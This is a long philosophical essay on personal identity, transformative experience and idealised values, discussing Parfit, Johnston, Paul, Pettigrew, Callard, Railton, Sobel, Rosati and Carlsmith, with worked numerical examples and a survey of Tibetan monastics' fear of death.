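According to Parfit, most people assume that their survival is a "further fact", separate from the continuity of their bodies and minds. This fact would have to be all or nothing, so any future person would either be you or be someone else. The continued existence of a soul would be such a fact, as would that of a Cartesian ego, a purely mental thing that has a person's experiences. Parfit thinks the evidence is against both. His own view, Reductionism, is that persons exist, but their existence involves nothing beyond a brain, a body and a series of thoughts, actions and other events. He compares persons to nations and political parties. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, one could ask whether it ended or carried on as one of the two new parties, but anyone who knew what the members did would already know everything that happened.

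Parfit also imagines a long series of operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing. In each later one, they replace a few more cells and change the patient's psychology a little more than in the one before. In the last, the person who wakes up has no connection with the patient. If survival is all or nothing, the patient must survive one of these operations but not the next, although the two differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change. Parfit finds this incredible and concludes that in the middle of the series "Am I about to die?" has no true answer.

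### One person becomes two

Parfit's main argument that identity is not what matters uses a different operation. He imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. People have survived the loss of one hemisphere, and he supposes that each of his hemispheres has the full range of abilities. Two people wake up, and each has his character and seems to remember his life.

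If only one transplant had worked, Parfit would clearly have survived. He finds it hard to believe that he would die because the second one worked too. But he can't be just one of the two resulting people, since nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. He also can't be both, because they are two different people who could meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither. Yet his relation to each contains everything that ordinary survival contains, so he should regard the operation as about as good as ordinary survival.

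Parfit argues that what matters is Relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Personal identity is Relation R plus the condition that it holds with only one future person. Parfit argues that this extra condition can't matter much, because the existence of a second survivor doesn't alter the relation to the first.

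Parfit accepts that the operation will probably always be impossible, because the lower brain can't be divided without damage. But surgeons have cut the connections between some patients' hemispheres, and he thinks these patients have two separate streams of consciousness. In Armstrong's terms, the imagined operation splinters "my survival", because it separates being the same person from being psychologically continuous. The two go together in every actual life, so nobody has had to choose which of them to care about.

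### How much less should one care?

Parfit wrote that his life once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that when he changed his view the walls disappeared. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's. Instead of thinking "I shall be dead", he could think that no future experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and this seemed less bad. He later withdrew, in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, the claim that one could describe reality fully without saying that people exist. A critic might therefore suspect that the new description of death is consoling because it leaves something out.

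The change in his feelings was moderate. He still cared much more about his own future than about a stranger's, and news of great pain to come would still have distressed him. Thinking hard about the arguments could suppress this concern, but only for a while. He expected the same of other people, since evolution would favour animals that care about their own futures whether or not the concern is justified.

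Whether special concern for one's own future is justified is a separate question. Some philosophers hold that if Reductionism is true, nobody has any reason for this concern. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. The Moderate Claim is that Relation R provides such a reason. He thinks both are defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. Martin (2009) argues in *Would It Matter All That Much if There Were No Selves?* that this concern is no harder to justify for people who doubt the self than for people who believe in it.

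Parfit's example of teletransportation shows why the facts don't settle how good survival is. A machine scans and destroys someone's body on Earth, and another builds an exact replica on Mars. A Reductionist should think this is about as good as ordinary survival, because neither involves a further fact. But someone who used to care only about the further fact could instead conclude that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replaced by a replica. Both people have the same world model and agree that the two outcomes are about equally good. They disagree about how good, possibly because one of them once valued something the other never believed in, which would make their values path-dependent.

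Parfit's firmer conclusion is that people may care less about the distant future as their psychological connections to it weaken. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone is half as connected to themselves in forty years as to themselves tomorrow. If their concern follows the connections, ten hours of pain in forty years counts as much as five hours tomorrow, so they could accept it to avoid six hours tomorrow. On the usual theory of self-interest, this is irrational because people must care equally about every part of their lives. Parfit rejects that requirement, but he still wants to criticise a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him in fifty years. He suggests calling such acts morally wrong rather than irrational, because the boy treats his older self much as he might treat a stranger.

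### Johnston's reply

Mark Johnston thinks that Parfit has misidentified what people care about. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) and related papers, he argues that ordinary concern for oneself never rested on a belief in a further fact. People want to go on living, and want the same for their friends and children, without first settling what a person consists of. Many may also picture the self as a soul or an ego, but their reasons don't depend on that picture, so they keep those reasons if they give it up. Strawson gave a similar reply about blame.

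Johnston also attacks the principle that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. He thinks Parfit relies on it. If everything consists of particles, and no particle matters in itself, the principle implies that nothing matters. Johnston concludes that a whole can matter even if its parts do not, as a painting can be valuable although its paint and canvas have little value alone. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* describes the exchange.

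Parfit answered in 1995 by restricting the principle to cases where the link between the facts is purely conceptual. Someone who knows about the trees on a hill learns nothing new on hearing that there is a copse there, but someone who knows about all the particles in a man still has a great deal to learn about him, so the restricted principle doesn't imply that only particles could matter. Parfit thinks identity is like the copse. Johnston replies that it can't be, because Parfit says that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against Reductionism, and such evidence is irrelevant to a purely conceptual truth. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* concludes that Johnston's objection succeeds, and tries to rescue Parfit's conclusions with the more radical Buddhist view that persons, like all composite things, are useful fictions.

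Johnston's objection to the principle seems right, but Parfit's divided-brain argument remains a problem for him because it rests on comparing one successful transplant with two rather than on the principle. Someone on Johnston's side could care about both of the resulting people and still hold that identity is what matters in lives that don't divide, which includes every life so far.

The two philosophers agree on most of the facts about persons. Their dispute resembles the one about Alfred, who may have loved Doggo in particular or may only have wanted a conscious puppy to be happy. If people cared about the further fact, Reductionism implies that what they cared about doesn't exist, and their values should change a lot. If they cared about psychological connections, their concern should fade as those connections weaken, and should extend to both people after a division. If they simply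 cared about themselves, whatever they turn out to consist of, nothing in ordinary life needs to change. Many people's concern may never have been definite enough to be only one of these.

Johnston has since come to think that more is at stake. Johnston's curriculum vitae lists a project on the destructive consequences of reductive naturalism for ordinary morality. Kowalczyk (2022) discusses the main argument in *Johnston versus Johnston*. Suppose a person is just a series of connected stages. Then the stages up to next Tuesday also form such a series, which Johnston calls a "personite". If persons matter morally and personites differ from them only in being parts of something longer, personites seem to matter too. A promise to meet someone across a lake would then also be a promise to countless beings who will cease to exist before reaching the other side. Johnston concludes that something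 is wrong with this picture of persons. Kowalczyk replies with Johnston's own earlier strategy of arguing from above, saying that being a complete series matters because being a person requires it, even if completeness seems trivial on its own.

### What Tibetan monastics fear

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who deny a lasting self fear death less. They compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

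Participants first rated how similar their personality, tastes, beliefs and goals would be in a week, a year and five years, and whether they had a core self that never changes (520 people). They then rated reasons for fearing death within a year, including the destruction of the self (1,585 people). Finally, they imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could take it or let it go to a stranger with the same disease, whom it might help for anything from a month to more than five years (1,181 people).

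| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine even if the stranger gained over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |
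| Scholars' ideal | not asked | 1.53 | 2.23 | not asked |

The researchers had predicted that the monastics would be the least afraid and the most generous, and found the opposite. Yet 95% of the monastics said they coped with the thought of death by remembering that no self stays the same over time. Their overall fear of death, which also covers fears about the effect on family and punishment in the hereafter, was no higher than in most of the other groups. They differed in their fear of the self ending, which the doctrine of no self is supposed to relieve.

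The monastics' answers to one question suggest that they were partly reciting doctrine. When asked how similar they would be in five years, all of them answered zero, meaning completely different. The question covered things such as likes, dislikes and ambitions, and few people who plan to stay in a monastery can expect all of these to change. Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they are the person who had their past experiences, because remembering an event makes it seem like one's own. Buddhist philosophers similarly hold that reflection can remove a belief in the self acquired from a philosophy or religion, but that only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of self. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

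This would explain why the monastics were no less afraid than other people, but not why they were more afraid. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine weakens the belief that a self passes from one life to the next, while the feeling of being one person within this life remains. Death then threatens the only self the monastics still feel they have. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other groups did, but someone can believe in rebirth without expecting to be the person reborn. If this explanation is right, fear first rises as people come to accept the doctrine, and would fall only when the feeling of being one person goes too.

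The study can't show that monastic training caused the fear. The researchers did not assign people to monasteries or measure their fear before they entered, and people who dread annihilation may be more drawn to monastic life. Monastics may also think about the destruction of the self more than others do. The researchers doubt that the result is a fluke, since they sampled two distant monasteries and the medicine task gave a consistent result. But they couldn't rule out that the monastics were more honest about the medicine, or thought their own lives would do more good than a stranger's. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, 2014) also found that the effects of a Buddhist upbringing were often significant but not always expected.

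The results for lay people give some support to Johnston. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese believed in a core self much less than Hindus and Americans did, but their fear of self-annihilation did not differ significantly. This could be because the fear never depended on the belief, or because lay Buddhists, like the monastics, deny the self while still feeling that they have one.

Parfit described the same gap in himself. He was convinced of Reductionism at what he called the reflective level, but expected that he would never completely lose the intuition that some future person must either be him or not. He compared this to being afraid when looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, even though he knew he was in no danger. Even so, he said he had come to mind his death less, an effect the monastics' training does not seem to have had on them.

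## Experiences that change what a person cares about

Parfit changed his mind about persons, but his feelings changed only partly. Experience can also change what people care about before they have revised any theory. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about such cases. It opens with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire permanently. Friends who have already accepted say that they love their new lives, but that no human can understand why. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) adds that there is reason to distrust them, because the bite may have distorted what they want.

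### Learning what something is like

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person learns something from it that they could not have learned any other way. The usual example is Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't stand, is an everyday example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who have only heard that it smells like dead rats don't know what it is like to taste it, or how much they will value the taste.

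An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or their idea of who they are. Tasting durian rarely does this. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are personally transformative and also teach a person something they could learn only by having the experience. She thinks having a first child is one for most people, though not for everyone. Going to college, joining the army and emigrating can also be transformative experiences.

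Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, attributes the change in new parents to intense, unfamiliar feelings and probably also to hormones, which change in fathers as well as mothers. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes seeing the change in others. After becoming parents, they liked their friends no less, but they now ranked time with their child above time with friends, when before they had ranked it below.

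### Why expected utility seems not to apply

Suppose that a couple can have a child and can afford one, and are deciding whether to do so. They picture life as parents and life without children, and compare the two, as guides for prospective parents recommend. Paul argues that this is not a rational way to decide, whichever option they choose:

1. To choose by expected utility, a person needs a value for each possible outcome, at least a rough one, as well as its probability.
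2. The couple want to base their choice on what having a child would be like for them, so the value of that outcome depends on what it would be like.
3. Having a first child is unlike any earlier experience, so nobody can know beforehand what it will be like.
4. The couple therefore can't know the value of having a child, even roughly.
5. If they assign it a value anyway, they have no evidence for that value. It may turn out to be right, but only by luck, and a choice based on it is not rational.

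Choosing to stay childless doesn't avoid the problem, because the couple would be comparing it with the same unknown. Paul also considers rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad or the one whose best outcome is best. These rules still require values for the outcomes. Paul argues that listing "it will be wonderful" and "it will be awful" as separate outcomes doesn't help either, because the couple would need to know how intense the wonder or the misery would be.

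Paul criticizes the modern idea that people can plan their own fulfilment by imagining it. She doesn't conclude that people should or shouldn't have children. A farmer who needs more workers, for example, can choose to have a child for that reason.

If having a child would change what the couple care about, parenthood has one value by their present preferences and another by the preferences they would have as parents. Knowing exactly how they would change would remove only part of the difficulty, because they would still have to decide which preferences to use.

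### Can other people's reports fill the gap?

Several philosophers think that prospective parents know more than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that bringing up a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives people some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that if the earlier experience was similar enough, it was the transformative one, and having a first child would not be. This preserves the claim that nobody can know a transformative experience in advance, but partly by definition, and it leaves open how many prospective parents are in Mary's position.

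Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that people can know the value of an experience even when they don't know what it is like. In their example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but can't describe it, so it is rational to look.

Reports about parenthood vary much more, but a person who doesn't know what parenthood is like can still use them as statistics. In Pettigrew's invented example, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no other relevant information could adopt these shares as probabilities. The expected value of becoming a parent is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, they should stay childless.

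The philosopher Sarah Moss doubts that such figures give people knowledge about their own case. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't say her own chance is 50%. In Pettigrew's example, if only 20% of people like her were unhappy as parents and 70% valued it at 3, the expected value would be +0.7 and the advice would reverse. Someone who is unsure which group they belong to can still estimate the value by averaging over the groups, though Moss's point makes that estimate less reliable.

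Paul's main objection is that choosing this way would alienate people from their own decisions. In her example, Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she reads the surveys and decides against having one. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should count for nothing. Pettigrew replies that the surveys are evidence about Sally's own utilities. Deferring to the majority on a moral question is different, because the majority's opinion is no evidence about one's own values. Pettigrew's reply seems right. If Sally has good reason to think that she differs from most of the people surveyed, she can also take that into account, although Paul doubts that anyone yet knows which traits matter.

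The mystery box example leaves out a further problem. People who look inside the box presumably still want the same things afterwards, but people who become vampires may not. If a survey found that every vampire was delighted, it would show what a person would think after becoming one, but not whether a human has reason to want to become one.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah, which resembles one of Harman's, shows that later approval can be weak evidence for a choice. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, her child will not face this risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she had it. "I'll be glad I did it" therefore supports both options equally, and it would be a terrible reason not to wait.

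### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it, instead of guessing whether they would enjoy it. Someone deciding whether to try durian would then ask whether they want to find out how it tastes. Paul calls this kind of discovery revelation, and thinks it can be valuable even when it involves hardship. A couple can choose parenthood for this reason without claiming to know how it will feel, and a couple who would rather not find out can reasonably decline.

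Pettigrew objects that this doesn't change the decision, because the only way to discover the taste of durian is to eat it. The proposal amounts to counting only the value of discovery. But Paul's argument shows at most that people can't know what the experience is like, which is one component of an outcome's value. They may still know a good deal about the outcome's moral value or its effect on their long-term goals, and they have no reason to ignore that knowledge. Pettigrew points out that one could equally tell people to count only the aesthetic value of each outcome.

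The objection is strong. If only discovery mattered, people would have the same reason to seek out any sufficiently strange experience, including prison. Paul could reply that some discoveries are worth more than others, but it is hard to see how anyone could rank them without the knowledge that Paul thinks people lack.

### Is the change a jump?

Experiences like becoming a parent seem to violate continuity, because a single event rearranges what a person cares about. Whether they do depends on how much the event changes the person's world model, and so on how one measures the distance between models. If the measure counts only factual beliefs, the model may hardly change. Mary knows all the physical facts about red before she first sees it, and new parents already knew that babies cry at night. On this measure, a small change in the model comes with a large change in values.

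The result is different if the measure also covers what people know by acquaintance. One way to include this is to compare people's forecasts of their own reactions before and after an experience. In Pettigrew's example, a prospective parent gives the three possible reactions probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the birth reveals that the parent has the happiest reaction, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 1. The total variation distance between the two forecasts is 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, so learning the answer to only one question has moved the parent's model a long way.

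On this measure, the value the parent expects from parenthood changes continuously. It can't change by more than the distance between the forecasts multiplied by 22, the gap between the best and worst reactions. Here it rises by 10.8, from −0.8 to 10, and the limit is 19.8. The measure isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on how much the person's values changed. A first taste of durian could also produce a distance of 0.9 without changing the taster's life.

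This calculation treats the parent's reaction as a fact to be discovered, like the film-goer's taste for thrillers. It doesn't cover changes in preference that don't come from learning, such as the effect of heroin on an addict's tastes. If hormones alone produced a parent's devotion, a drug might do the same without teaching the parent anything. The parent's values could then change a great deal while their model stayed the same, and no choice of distance measure would make that change smooth. But this wouldn't be the kind of discontinuity that matters for learning, because an improvement in the model wouldn't have caused it.

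Parenthood probably involves both kinds of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry extends the transformation to people who adopt, which suggests that pregnancy and birth are not essential to it. Paul thinks people's preferences often change because they discover what an experience is like. To test this, researchers would have to separate what new parents learn from what happens to their bodies, which is difficult.

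Pettigrew saw rankings change in new parents, but this is weak evidence that their values jumped, since a ranking can flip while the values behind it change smoothly.

### What surveys of parents show

Most of the survey evidence that Paul cites is about well-being. Parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than other people, while people who never had children report about the same life satisfaction as parents whose children have left. The sociologist Robin Simon reported in 2008 that no group of parents, whether sorted by income, marital status, gender, race or education, had higher emotional well-being than non-parents. A 2013 study by Nelson and colleagues found that fathers were more satisfied with their lives than men without children, but that mothers were not more satisfied than women without children.

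None of this shows whether parents' values changed. A mother may be more tired and less satisfied than before and still value her child above everything else. Many of these comparisons also involve different people, and those who have children may have wanted different things from the start. Paul does mention sociological evidence that having a child can make people value parenthood even if they would have disliked it before, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

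Better evidence would come from asking the same people about their values before and after a birth. Researchers would also need to question people who stayed childless over the same years, since values can change with age. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, partly to find out whether new parents feel that they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. That would test Paul's claim about knowledge more directly than the claim about preferences, since people can feel this and still want the same things. Expectant parents may also have started to change before the first survey.

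In a shorter essay, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew also cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift toward those of their new country. This change is presumably gradual, even though the move itself happens on a single day.

### Giving weight to past and future selves

Pettigrew proposes that someone who can predict how an experience would change their values should decide on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Each self has its own utilities, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected weighted average of those utilities.

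In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri has to choose between training for the police and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation work would suit the values she has always had, and her past, present and future selves would all give it a utility of 6. She gives police work only 2, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects that as a police officer she would come to rate the work at 18. If her future self as a police officer has weight w, and her past and present selves share the rest, police work is worth

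2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w.

| Weight on the future police officer | Value of police work | Value of conservation work | Aneri's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| ⅓ (three equal selves) | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | Police |

Aneri's information and forecast are the same in every row, and only the weight differs. Near w = 0.25, the group loses little from a small error in the weight, but her individual selves have much more at stake. Her present self rates police work 4 points below conservation work, and her future self as a police officer would rate it 12 points above what she would get from conservation.

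Pettigrew thinks people must give some weight to their future selves, whom their decisions affect, and some to past selves who made sacrifices for them. These duties still allow a range of weights. Putting all the weight on the future would be a mistake, because people living under oppression would then have reason to make peace with it if that were an easier way to become satisfied than fighting it. The child who asked one parent instead of the other to get the easier goal made the same kind of choice.

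Pettigrew also gives less weight to selves whose values are far from the person's present ones. His reason comes from an example of Parfit's. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit land signs a document that gives it to the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, as if she had made the promise to someone else.

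Suppose the weight of Aneri's future self is 3 divided by the gap between her future and present ratings of police work. This rule is invented, but it fits the idea. The gap is 16, so the weight is about 0.19 and police work is worth 2 + (3/16 × 16) = 5. It would still be worth 5 if the job would make her fanatical and she would come to rate it at 1,800. An option therefore can't be rated highest just because it would change her values drastically.

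The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports Paul's 2022 objections that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people and that it has to compare utilities before and after the change on a single scale. This comparison matters for Aneri because the critical weight rises from ¼ to ½ if 18 on her future scale corresponds to only 10 on her present one. Fixed reference states would settle the scale, but a transformative experience might change their value too.

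### Opting, drifting and aspiring

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about these choices before Paul, called a decision big if it changes the core of a person and can't be undone. In a 2006 paper she distinguished opting, in which someone knowingly makes such a decision, from drifting, in which they arrive at a similar change through a series of small steps without noticing where the steps lead. (Drifting in this sense may come to an end, unlike drift as defined earlier.)

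Love often changes what people care about gradually. After several decades together, a couple may have preferences and plans that neither could have imagined when they met, though no single smile, coffee or dinner transformed them.

Drifting can lead people to places they would have refused to go in one step, even if they approve of each step when they take it. Suppose jobs lie on a scale from 0 (complete freedom) to 10 (complete regimentation), and a person's values lie on the same scale and soon adjust to match their job. A job gains one point of utility for each point up the scale, perhaps because the pay is better, but loses the square of its distance from the person's values. Someone whose job and values are at 0 would refuse a job at 10, which gains 10 points but loses 100. They would accept a job at 0.5, which gains 0.5 and loses only 0.25. Once their values have moved to 0.5, a job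 at 1 is just as attractive. After twenty such steps they have the job at 10, which they would originally have rated 90 points below the one they had.

This story is consistent with continuity, since each small change in the person's situation changes their values only a little. Pettigrew's rule of giving less weight to distant selves wouldn't prevent the gradual change if the person applied it only to the next step, because the next self is always close. A sudden change is safer than a gradual one in this respect, because someone who receives Dracula's offer at least knows that there is something to decide and can ask for advice.

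A person could guard against drifting if they judged each change by the values they started with, much as the robot in the corridor could always translate from its first model. But this would also rule out many good changes, such as coming to love music they would have disliked at ten.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" for the gradual work of acquiring a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. Someone might take a class in classical music because they suspect that they are missing something, and struggle to stay interested. Joining a gym to become a person who enjoys exercise is different, because the person already values the health that exercise brings.

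Aspiration is puzzling because of a dilemma that Callard adapts from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows rationally from their old ones, it was already implicit in them, and the person has only worked out what the old values implied. If the new value has no rational connection with the old ones, the change wasn't the person's own doing. The dilemma also applies to translating utilities from one world model to another. A rule that derives the new utilities entirely from the old ones can't produce a really new value, but without such a rule the new values seem arbitrary.

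Callard's answer is that the standard comes from the person's later self. The music student measures their efforts against a listener they have not yet become and only partly understand, though their understanding improves as they go. The student's present desires cause the change, so the future doesn't have to cause the past, but whether those desires succeed depends on the later self's standards.

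This describes the music student well, but it also seems to fit someone joining a cult. The recruit may struggle through the early meetings, rely on teachers, and gradually come to see what the members see. The later self will approve of the whole process. Callard says that teachers and other influences usually can't change people in this way unless those people take part in the change, but recruits do take part. To tell the two cases apart, one has to ask whether there was something valuable to learn, and neither the later self's approval nor the smoothness of the change settles that.

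## A person who knew everything

The cult recruit's later self may approve of the change only because it knows too little about the cult. Some philosophers therefore hold that what is good for people depends on what they would want with complete information. This gives a definite answer only if people's values converge as they learn, and converge to the same place whatever order they learn things in.

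### Lonnie and his adviser

Peter Railton gave the best-known version of this idea in 1986. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make his stomach worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

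Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not for himself. This matters because the two have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a version of them who knew everything wouldn't want to look it up. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, notes that even leading critics count Railton's approach as an improvement on simpler theories.

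The idea is most attractive when someone is missing a plain fact. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. But if she wants a happy marriage, learning this corrects only her instrumental values. The philosopher David Enoch doubts that the idea makes sense beyond such cases. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of this debate that quotes his 2005 comparison with a watch, we want a watch to have a charged battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to charge it. On Railton's theory, the adviser's wishes make something good for Lonnie, so why should a better-informed adviser count for more? Lonnie wants to feel better, and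 knowing about dehydration helps with that, but it is harder to say what better information is for when the question is what to want for its own sake.

### Living every life

An adviser on how to live would need to know what different lives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. He thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, as Paul says of parenthood, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent decades in a large city can move to a remote village, but can no longer find out what it is like to live there and know nothing else.

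If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect the ratings of the later ones. In an invented example, suppose a village life has a quality of 5, a city life 6 and a life of great fame 10. The adviser rates each life at its quality plus half the difference between that quality and the previous life's.

| Order of lives | Rating of the village | Rating of the city |
|---|---|---|
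| Fame, village, city | 5 + ½(5 − 10) = 2.5 | 6 + ½(6 − 5) = 6.5 |
| Fame, city, village | 5 + ½(5 − 6) = 4.5 | 6 + ½(6 − 10) = 4 |

Both advisers have lived all three lives, but the first recommends the city over the village and the second recommends the village over the city, because whichever life each lived straight after fame seemed dull.

Sobel thinks the best remedy is amnesia. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Each life is then fresh while it lasts, but the adviser has to choose between them at the end, while remembering all of them at once. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it. Someone who also remembers being famous may see contentment in the village as mere ignorance. If so, memories of one life again colour the adviser's view of another, which the amnesia was meant to prevent.

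He has three further objections. The shock might drive the adviser insane. The adviser's outlook would also change over time, so its advice would depend on when it was asked. And it might regard its ordinary self as we might regard a severely brain-damaged version of ourselves, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

The worry about insanity seems weak, because we can suppose the adviser's mind would cope. The problem of order is more serious. The adviser could write down a rating at the end of each life, before its memories return, but the villager's 5 and the city dweller's 6 would be as hard to compare as Aneri's present and future ratings of police work.

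Copies of the adviser could also live the lives in all six possible orders and average their ratings. Under the invented rule, the village averages 4 and the city 5.5, which restores the correct ranking. But this works only because each life has a definite quality that the order distorts. If the lives change what the adviser cares about, there is no such quality to measure, and the average is a compromise between different people. A proposal that builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament also produces a compromise. In it, versions of a person who developed along different routes vote and trade with one another. None of them needs amnesia, but the outcome depends on who gets a seat and how they vote.

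Other replies lower the standard. *Against utilitarianism* objects that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, which no way of judging lives could provide. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis the outline describes, accepts rough rankings because people already compare flavours of ice cream well enough without precision. A reader of the outline adds that a theory need not rank every pair of lives. If some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and some prefer the other, the two may be incomparable. These replies are reasonable if the disagreements are about close calls, but people most want advice when choosing between very different lives.

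### The chameleon

Connie Rosati made two other objections in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati first argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to know fully what this is like for the friends. If the person lacks empathy, they may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

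Rosati's second objection is that nobody could be such an adviser. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. It normally takes a certain kind of person to appreciate either life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring one.

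Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that the objections apply only to complete information, and not to a theory that appeals to what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing. Fumagalli calls the version with complete information extreme and untenable. He instead defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment, and says that the amount of information this takes can vary from one choice to another.

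This retreat is sensible for a choice between two medical treatments, because a patient can learn the few relevant facts in any order. But it brings back the problem of path dependence when someone is choosing what to live for. People who learn everything end up with the same information, whereas people with time for only a thousand books will read different ones, and the first few may determine which they pick up next.

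### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith has taken something like the ideal-adviser view as his best guess about ethics, but doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. He begins by contrasting people with a simple robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular slot in its code. They can make Clippy as knowledgeable as they like and then check that the slot is unchanged. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into coherent values, so nobody can test the process by checking whether it left the person's values unchanged.

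Carlsmith then asks what a fully informed version of himself would be like. It would need far more memory and concepts than any human has, so he imagines a "galaxy Joe" with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something that Carlsmith has no concept for, a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that made galaxy Joe. It still isn't clear whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become as alien to him as a paperclip maximiser.

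The same question can arise about a single book. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would make them an egoist too. If full information includes reading the novel, the altruist's idealized values are egoistic. If it doesn't, leaving the novel out needs a justification, and the obvious one is that the altruist currently dislikes egoism.

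The order in which a person learns things matters here as well. In Carlsmith's everyday example, a person meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Someone who met another partner might read Seneca thirty years later and get much less out of it. Perhaps such accidents stop mattering once a person has learned everything, but complete information guarantees only that people share the same world model. The robots that reached a six-cell corridor by different routes had the same world model but different values.

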